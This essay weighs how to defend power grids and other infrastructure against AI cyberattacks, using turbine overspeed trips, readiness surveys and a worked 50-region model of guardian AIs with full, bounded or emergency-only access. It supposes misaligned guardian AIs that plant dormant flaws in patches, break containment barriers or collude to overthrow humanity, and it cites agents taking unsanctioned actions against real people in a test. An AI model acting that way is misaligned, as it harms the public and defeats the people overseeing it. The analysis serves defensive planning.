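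For example, a typical large steam turbine on a 60-hertz grid turns at 3,600 revolutions per minute, and the electrical load on its generator keeps it from speeding up. If the generator's breaker opens while steam keeps flowing, the turbine speeds up until it tears itself apart. Control software normally closes the steam valves in time. An intruder who controlled that software could open the breaker, hold the valves open and show the operators a normal speed.

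A mechanical overspeed trip prevents this with a bolt inside the spinning shaft. The bolt's center of mass lies slightly to one side of the shaft's axis, so rotation pushes it outward, and a spring holds it in. The outward force is

*F* = *meω*²

where *m* is the bolt's mass, *e* is the distance of its center of mass from the axis, and *ω* is the speed of rotation in radians per second. Suppose the bolt weighs 100 grams and its center of mass is 1 centimeter off the axis. At normal speed, the force is about 142 newtons. At 110% of normal speed, it is about 172 newtons, so the engineers set the spring to give way there.

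Once the bolt starts to move, *e* grows, and the outward force rises by about 17 newtons per millimeter. If the spring's resistance rises by only 10, the bolt snaps out instead of creeping. It hits a lever, which releases the oil pressure holding a steam valve open, and a strong spring slams the valve shut.

All of this has to happen quickly. Suppose the rotor at normal speed stores as much energy as the turbine produces in four seconds at full power. The stored energy grows with the square of the speed, so if the load disappears and full steam continues for *t* seconds,

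(speed / normal speed)² = 1 + *t*/4

The turbine reaches 110% of normal speed after 0.84 seconds and 120% after 1.76 seconds. If the valve shuts 0.3 seconds after the bolt moves, the speed peaks at about 113%, or slightly more because of steam already past the valve. No operator could react in time. An AI might, but only with an accurate speed reading and a valve that responded to its commands. The bolt needs neither, and an intruder can't change its setting over a network.

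The bolt protects only against overspeed, though. An intruder could still cut off the turbine's electricity by shutting it down repeatedly. In the Aurora test of 2007, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by opening its breaker and reclosing it out of step with the grid. An overspeed bolt wouldn't have helped, because the jolt of reconnection caused the damage. That danger needs a separate limit, such as a relay that prevents badly timed reconnection and can't be reprogrammed remotely.

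Mechanical devices have their own faults. A bolt can stick, and testing it fully means running the turbine too fast on purpose. Many newer turbines use electronic speed sensors instead because they are more precise and easier to test. A utility could keep a bolt as a backup, or give the electronic trip its own hardware with no network connection, like the safety instrumented systems in refineries. The turbine also needs a second steam valve in case the first jams.

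Steffenson argues that such redesigns are becoming better value as the cost of continuous defense rises, but gives no figures. Whether a redesign is worth the money probably depends on the machine. A backup trip costs little compared with a turbine, but there may be no way, at any price, to physically prevent every harmful combination of breakers in a national grid.

### Analogue backups against military AI

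Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, recommend physical backups because some attackers may be impossible to remove. They worry about AI agents that militaries build to attack power, water and fuel systems without human direction. If its makers lost control of it, such an agent could spread copies of itself across the internet. Defenders would have to find every copy and might never know whether they had succeeded.

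Dubber and Lazar want operators to divide their networks so that an intruder in a water plant can't reach the power grid. They also recommend manual overrides, analogue fail-safes, paper or other non-digital copies of critical records, and recovery plans that work without any compromised network. Staff could then keep essential services going while they rebuilt the computers. Dubber and Lazar also support AI that detects intruders inside infrastructure. They see analogue equipment as a second layer of defense and aren't asking for a general return to manual operation.

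They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they concede that running one across scattered machines would be slow and difficult. But they point out that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, which were much simpler and couldn't adapt to their targets, caused more than $14 billion in damage. The backups would be useful against worms like those even if no military agent ever escaped.

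### How long plants can run by hand

Manual backups work only if people can use them for long enough. In November 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition warned that few organizations can. *New report urges stronger OT security…* (The IT Nerd, 2026) gives the coalition's figure that only 15% of survey respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

The coalition took the number from the ninth annual survey by the SANS Institute, a company that trains and certifies security staff. *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026) presented the survey a week before the coalition's report. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that 696 industrial security professionals took part and that 40% didn't know how long their sites could run by hand. That means about one in four of those who did know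 had sites that could run by hand for more than 48 hours.

These figures are people's estimates; they don't come from switching off the computers. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. Even so, the estimates may be more likely to be too optimistic than too alarmist. In a separate survey that Hinton describes, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack. Zorz (2026) also reports, in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, that security chiefs are more confident than their engineers.

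A 2023 figure sounds more reassuring, with 56% of organizations telling the SANS Institute that they had a documented, rehearsed plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an attack. The two numbers don't show a collapse in readiness, because the questions differ. A plant can have a good plan for its first night without computers but lack the staff to keep running two nights later.

Recovery often takes longer than two days. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that 19% of incidents took more than a month to put right. Plants may have run normally for part of that time, but recovery is slow for good reason. The SANS Institute explains that, besides reloading servers, staff have to check the control logic, alarm limits and interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of actions.

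Many organizations also get little practice. In Christopher's survey of 330 professionals, only a third said their organizations tested recovery of their industrial systems, and 16% said they never formally tested their resilience plans. Just 29% used cyber-informed engineering to protect their most important functions. An AI could help by writing procedures and running drills on a simulator, but staff would still have to turn the valves by hand.

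### Old devices, new flaws and insiders

Some equipment is too old to patch. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's recommendations are excellent but 15 or 20 years late. Some control systems have run for decades, and their owners can't easily replace them or even isolate them without disrupting essential services. This is a serious problem for an AI that only writes patches. Operators can add a mechanical trip, or place a small guard device in front of the old controller, without changing the controller itself. Installing either may still require shutting the plant down temporarily.

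Newer equipment has the opposite problem, because each update can bring new flaws. Suppose updates add ten serious flaws a year, and an AI visits once a year and removes 90% of those present. The number just before each visit, *N*, settles where

*N* = 0.1*N* + 10

so *N* is about 11, and about one flaw remains after each visit. If the visits stop, the total grows by ten a year. An attacker may need only one. The utility can do better by having the AI examine each update before anyone installs it, and by replacing complicated software with something that rarely needs updating.

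The calculation also treats all flaws as equally easy to find. But the flaws that remain are the ones the AI was too weak to spot, and a stronger AI attacker might find them the following year. A superintelligent attacker would make this problem much worse. By contrast, the turbine's bolt doesn't become easier to defeat as AI improves, unless the attacker can get a person or a robot to tamper with it.

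An insider or saboteur with a wrench can disable a physical limit such as a bolt, and one with explosives can destroy a transformer whose software is perfect. A resident AI might notice an employee's odd behavior sooner, but it couldn't stop the explosion either. Infrastructure needs locks, guards and spare equipment with or without a resident AI. A saboteur has to visit each site, while malicious code can reach hundreds at once. Physical limits also restrain an insider who attacks through a computer.

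A utility that uses a visiting AI still depends on it for the next repair, but losing that AI does harm more slowly than losing a resident one. A resident AI's protection may vanish within seconds if it fails during an attack. If a visiting AI becomes unavailable, its earlier repairs still work, and security declines over months as new flaws appear. The utility therefore has time to find another AI or hire people, provided enough people still understand the code.

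Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If one AI writes patches for most utilities, a flaw in its work could reach all of their equipment, and an AI with bad goals could add one on purpose. Reviewers might miss the flaw, especially if the AI were much more capable than they were. Installing patches in stages might not expose it either if it stayed inactive, as the SolarWinds code did. Machine-checked proofs offer better protection for the properties they cover, and people can inspect a mechanical limit without understanding the AI's code.

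Commercial pressure may also make an AI's temporary access permanent. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with more than 35 technology and security services to embed its models in their products. Some of these products may only examine code before release. But a utility that leaves one of them running on its control network with the power to make changes has a resident defender again, and needs the same limits on the defender's access.

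## Whether decoupling defeats its own purpose

Engineers can keep infrastructure independent of a guardian AI by limiting the AI's access, or by hardening equipment so that it doesn't need a permanent defender. Either way, the guardian has less access to the infrastructure than a successful attacker would. That may be worthwhile when the attackers are criminals, but it could be fatal against a hostile superintelligence.

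Such an attacker could strike every region at once, so that no region could lend technicians or spare parts to another. It could also use routes that nobody had foreseen. A guardian with a short list of permitted actions might identify a way to stop the attack that wasn't on the list, and operators couldn't extend the list fast enough. If the two AIs were equally capable, the guardian would probably lose because it had less reach.

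*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an example of an unexpected route, in which hackers could force digital thermostats to switch on and off every few minutes, creating power surges that burn out transformers. Transformers can take years to replace. Because the thermostats are in people's homes, even a guardian that controlled every substation couldn't correct them and could only cut off power to the neighborhood.

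Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favors whoever attacks infrastructure, partly because utilities are slow to patch their software. An attacker has to find only one gap. If a region has 1,000 possible ways in, and its defenders have a 99.9% chance of closing each one, the chance that they close them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Defenders also have to obey the law. They generally need an owner's permission to change a thermostat or search a server, while an attacker can hijack either. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a broader warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

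So far, AI has changed the scale of real attacks more than their methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC saw a marked increase in AI-driven attacks from September, but that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. NCSC head Richard Horne expects AI to exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. AI also helps defenders fix such flaws, which doesn't require an AI inside a substation. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than 1,000 in a month.

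A superintelligence, though, might find routes that today's attackers never would. OpenAI's models have already found their own ways into Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's simulated network. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of the fastest run at about $50, so price alone wouldn't stop an attacker from trying thousands of targets at once.

### Buterin's case for local defenses

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks a single powerful protector is the wrong answer to this threat. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power. (The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.) He warns that central authorities are often the source of the risk, and wants tools that keep people safe whoever is in charge, human or AI. Under one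 of his proposals, utilities and other owners or operators of equipment would be liable if an AI hijacked it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to harden it beforehand.

Buterin applied these ideas to superintelligence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). "AI 2027" is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario greatly increases the leading AI's powers while hardly improving everyone else's defenses. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install protective equipment in people's buildings.

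His local defenses depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the hostile AI doesn't control them all.
- The hostile AI can't hack every region's defenses at once.
- It doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

A guardian with full access to every region would put the first two at risk. If it turned hostile, it would already control the defenses everywhere. If an attacker captured it, that one hack would give them access to every region. Buterin similarly argues that a powerful AI could turn top-down defenses in general into weapons. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves".

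Buterin admits he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. He expects developers who have a superintelligent bug finder to run it before each release, leaving attackers little to find. Some bugs would survive because people's intentions are hard to state exactly, and others because nobody bothers to secure unimportant programs. He thinks neither reason applies to bugs that would let an attacker take complete control of a system that keeps people alive. He adds that if a vast number of superintelligent AIs couldn't write secure code for such a system, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

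A power grid fits this argument only partly. AI might well help engineers guarantee a simple goal, such as preventing anyone outside the utility from replacing a relay's software. But the right moment for that relay to trip depends on thousands of other devices. Spain's blackout involved badly chosen settings, which a tool that checked only for coding errors would have missed.

Buterin also argues that the defense doesn't have to succeed completely. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if its attack would probably fail in part. For example, if it blacked out 40 of 50 regions, people in the other ten would still have electricity, and they would have a strong reason to shut the AI down. This deterrent would be weaker against an AI with little to lose, such as one that expects its developer to replace it soon.

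### How much a lead is worth

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that armor is better when it is feasible. But he points out that societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone enough armor to make murder impossible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that weaker AIs with bad goals may be tolerable but the most powerful ones must have good goals. He also fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, perhaps because the leading AI thought of a strategy they had missed or sabotaged their countermeasures.

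Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the value of a six-month lead depends on how AI's power grows. If every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. For instance, if power doubles every six months, an AI with a six-month lead always has twice the power of its rival.

If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio itself increases. Suppose the leader's power after *t* months is proportional to 1/(24 − *t*), and the follower reaches each level six months later. Then

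leader's power / follower's power = (30 − *t*) / (24 − *t*)

The leader starts with 1.25 times the follower's power, and has twice as much after 18 months and seven times as much after 23. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which the first AI to make some breakthrough uses it to find all the other breakthroughs before anyone catches up.

Tom Davidson, who took part in the discussion, thinks defenders could tolerate a six-month delay because deploying new physical infrastructure takes years. His argument is less reassuring for the grid, where an attacker could cause a blackout using breakers that utilities installed long ago. However, much of the equipment that limits damage is also already in place.

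Abram Demski raised a different problem. If the best AIs were all misaligned and had formed a coalition, people would have to ask that coalition for their defensive technology, and the AIs could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version. Davidson suggested having human experts draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defenses to compare with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence that the AI had bad goals. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on which omissions were suspicious.

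Demski's objection weakens Buterin's case, but it weakens the case for a guardian with full access even more. The guardian would come from the same developers as the other leading AIs. If all of those AIs were misaligned, giving one of them control of every substation would hardly protect anyone. The claim that a guardian with less reach would lose assumes that an aligned guardian of roughly equal power exists.

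### Fifty regions

A hypothetical example can show what a country gains and risks by giving such a guardian more access. Suppose the country has 50 regions, each with a 10% chance per year of being successfully attacked if unguarded. Without a guardian, an average of five regions would be successfully attacked each year.

A guardian that only watches halves the risk. One with bounded authority, meaning a short list of permitted actions, cuts it by 80%, and one with full access cuts it by 95%. But the guardian itself fails in 1% of years. Its failure takes down no regions if it only watches, two if it has bounded authority, and all 50 if it has full access. The average yearly loss is

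50*a* + *pf*

where *a* is each region's remaining chance of a successful attack, *p* is the chance that the guardian fails, and *f* is the number of regions its failure takes down.

| Guardian | Attack risk per region | Regions lost to attacks | Regions lost to the guardian | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches only | 5% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Bounded authority | 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
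| Full access | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Full access has the lowest average loss, although the guardian causes two-thirds of the remaining losses, and those come all at once. The chance that the guardian takes down the whole country at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With bounded authority, the chance of losing all 50 regions in one year is practically zero if attacks on different regions are independent.

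Losing 50 regions at once would be much worse than losing them at different times, because no region would have power, crews or spare parts to help the others recover. An average counts the two as equally bad. If a total collapse is more than about 1.5 times as bad as 50 separate losses, bounded authority is the better choice.

Full access also loses its lead on the average if the guardian fails slightly more often. The two designs are equal when

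0.25 + 50*p* = 1 + 2*p*

which gives a failure rate of about 1.6% a year. The country would have trouble finding out whether its guardian was above or below that rate. It would need about 190 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was lower. Tests in separate regions could collect those years faster, but they might miss a fault that appears only when one guardian controls the whole country.

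Moving from watching to bounded authority is a much easier choice. With these numbers, watching alone would have the lower average loss only if the guardian failed in more than 75% of years.

### An attack on every region at once

The example has so far left out the attacker that worries critics of decoupling most. Suppose that in a fraction *c* of years, a hostile superintelligence attacks all 50 regions together. Let *s*₁ be the share of these attacks that succeed against a guardian with bounded authority, and *s*₂ the share that succeed against one with full access. Full access then lowers the chance of losing everything only if

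*c*(*s*₁ − *s*₂) > *p*

The left side is the risk of simultaneous attack that deeper access removes, and the right side is the risk added by the guardian's failure.

If *p* is 1%, and half of the attacks succeed against bounded authority and a tenth against full access, *c* must exceed 2.5% to satisfy this condition. The table shows results on either side of that threshold.

| Years with a coordinated attack | Total loss within 50 years, bounded authority | Total loss within 50 years, full access | Average yearly loss, bounded authority | Average yearly loss, full access |
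|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0% | 39% | 1.02 regions | 0.75 regions |
| 2% | 39% | 45% | 1.52 regions | 0.85 regions |
| 5% | 72% | 53% | 2.27 regions | 1.00 region |

The critics could be right if attacks on the whole country are common enough and full access stops many more of them, because a country that limits its guardian is then more likely to lose everything. If a coordinated attack happens in 2% of years, a country that gives its guardian full access loses fewer regions on average but is more likely to lose all of them.

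The result also depends heavily on whether the attacker can capture the guardian. Capturing a guardian with full access would be attractive because one success would give the attacker all 50 regions. If this raised the share of successful attacks from 10% to 30%, full access would no longer have any advantage in the chance of total loss shown in the last row.

Even in that row, the country has roughly even odds at best over 50 years. Hardening could improve those odds under either design. If regions used different equipment and had physical limits on damage, fewer simultaneous attacks would succeed, leaving less risk for deeper access to remove.

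### Barriers that hold both AIs

Critics can also argue that limits on a superintelligent guardian are either unnecessary or useless. If engineers can build barriers that hold a superintelligence, they could put them around the grid to keep the hostile AI out, and the guardian would have little to do there. If no such barriers exist, the guardian could break through its own limits at any time, and the grid's safety would depend on its restraint, much as Goertzel's proposal relied on the nanny's goals.

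This argument is largely right about a guardian with bad goals, because it would be another hostile superintelligence. Today's models have also given people little reason to trust their restraint. The AI Security Institute found that AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations.

However, many failures, such as crashes and faulty updates, don't involve any attempt to get around a barrier like a one-way link. Such a barrier might therefore still contain most of a well-meaning guardian's failures, even if a superintelligence could eventually break it.

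Breaking a barrier also takes time and may leave evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed many hours to take over Zero Energy. A superintelligence might need far less time. But if it had to break into 50 separately built networks, people would have more chances to notice than if it already had the passwords to all of them.

The barriers mostly hinder an honest guardian, because it would stay within its limits even when breaking them would save a region, while an attacker would ignore any limits. The guardian's owners can partly make up for this by having it help strengthen the barriers before any attack, with full cooperation that a hostile AI wouldn't have.

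### Several guardians

The country could divide its regions among several guardians so that no single failure reached them all. Suppose five guardians each have full access to ten regions, and each fails in 1% of years. The average yearly loss is still 0.75 regions, because failures are five times as frequent but take down a fifth as many regions. But if the guardians fail independently, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

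They probably wouldn't be that independent. If one failure in ten came from a fault that all five shared, such as a blind spot, the chance of total loss would be 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. The 50-year risk is much lower than 39%, but the yearly risk is ten million times what it would be if the five were fully independent.

Demski expects AIs to share many faults. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, he argues that even if there were hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies, they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data. A country could reduce the overlap in faults by choosing guardians from different developers and running them on different hardware with separate sources of updates, but it couldn't easily test how much overlap remained.

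Guardians with bad goals might also work together. Lukas Finnveden thinks that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another participant replied that one of the AIs might do better by siding with humans against the rest for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis objected that humans couldn't verify or enforce such a deal.

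No superintelligences exist, so nobody can settle this by observing them. But separate guardians would at least have to find each other, communicate and agree on a plan, whereas a single guardian with full access could act alone. The country could make cooperation between guardians harder by not connecting them directly.

Having several guardians would be most valuable if some were aligned and others weren't. Davidson thinks Buterin's argument should make people happier about a world where only one company learns to align its AI, and sees it as a reason not to merge all development into one project. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects alignment work to set a company back by more than that. If he is right, the aligned guardian in the example might have to protect its ten regions from more powerful opponents.

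### Full access that opens only in an emergency

The country could also keep the guardian's access closed until an emergency, extending the temporary access that utilities already grant. If access were open only 1% of the time, a failure at a random moment would have a 1% chance of happening while it was open. The chance that the guardian took down all 50 regions within 50 years would fall from 39% to about 0.5%. As with temporary access at a single substation, the reduction would be much smaller if the guardian were hijacked or hostile.

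Somebody has to decide when to open the access. Buterin describes a comparable reserve power in *d/acc*, though its purpose is to slow AI down. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign off every week. Any of these bodies could halt the hardware by withholding its signature. Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. He argues that holding this power in reserve until then would do little harm to developers.

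A guardian would need the opposite default. Buterin's hardware stops if the signers do nothing, whereas the guardian's access would stay closed. If all three signatures were necessary, an attacker could lock the guardian out by cutting off a single signer. If each signer independently had a 95% chance of being reachable in an emergency, all three would be reachable only about 86% of the time, but at least two would be reachable more than 99% of the time. The country might therefore accept any two signatures, but an attacker who wanted to open the access would then have to corrupt only two signers.

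The signers also have to act quickly. A guardian with permanent read access could have its plan ready, but it couldn't save a transformer that burned out while officials were still checking the alarm. Emergency access therefore suits slow attacks and recovery better than attacks that do their damage in minutes, which local devices have to handle. Operators also need to practice opening emergency access, because otherwise its faults would first appear during a crisis. They could rehearse in one region at a time, so that a mistake couldn't spread to the other 49.

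### Access and dependence

Access and dependence can occur in any combination, but much of the case against decoupling treats them as the same thing. Access is what the guardian can reach, and dependence is what stops working without it. For example, a fire department can break into any building in its city, but the shops don't need firefighters inside to open.

| | Service continues without it | Service stops without it |
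|---|---|---|
| Little access | A monitor behind a one-way link | A login checker that every operator has to pass |
| Full access | A guardian that acts only during attacks | An AI that balances the grid's supply and demand every second |

Decoupling infrastructure from a guardian removes the dependence on it but doesn't have to remove its access. The guardian could still reach every region, even though each region could run without it. So a country that thought full access was necessary could still decouple its infrastructure, and would gain a lot by doing so.

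In the 50-region example, the guardian with full access took down every region whenever it failed. Suppose instead that four failures in five are crashes, and that the regions keep running through a crash. They lose their protection, for the rest of the year at worst, but not their power. The average yearly loss is then at most

0.25 + 0.002 × 50 + 0.008 × 4.75 ≈ 0.39 regions

The first term covers ordinary attacks. The second covers the 0.2% of years in which the guardian does something harmful everywhere, and the third covers the extra attacks that succeed while it is down. The average is about half of the earlier 0.75, and the chance of a total loss within 50 years from the guardian's own failures falls from 39% to just under 10%. The remaining risk comes from the guardian's harmful actions, and only limiting its access could prevent those.

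Keeping access and dependence apart takes continual effort. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "irreversible entanglement", in which organizations that rely on AI outperform those that don't, so more and more work passes to AI and people lose the skills they would need to take it back. Eventually nobody can switch the AI off without risking collapse. A guardian with full access would be especially prone to this. Because it could already operate every breaker, a utility could save money by letting it handle routine switching too, and in a few years might have no operators who could manage without it.

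Regular drills would reveal this drift. Each region could switch its guardian off for one day a year, on a date attackers didn't know. Failure to get through the day would show that the region had become dependent. With the example's numbers, the drills would add only about 0.013 regions to the average yearly loss.

A region whose equipment ran well without the guardian on a quiet day might still lose power within hours of losing the guardian's protection if a hostile superintelligence were constantly attacking it. The region would depend on the guardian for its survival, even though no command or current passed through the guardian. To escape that kind of dependence, the region would have to harden its equipment enough to hold out until people could repair or replace the guardian.
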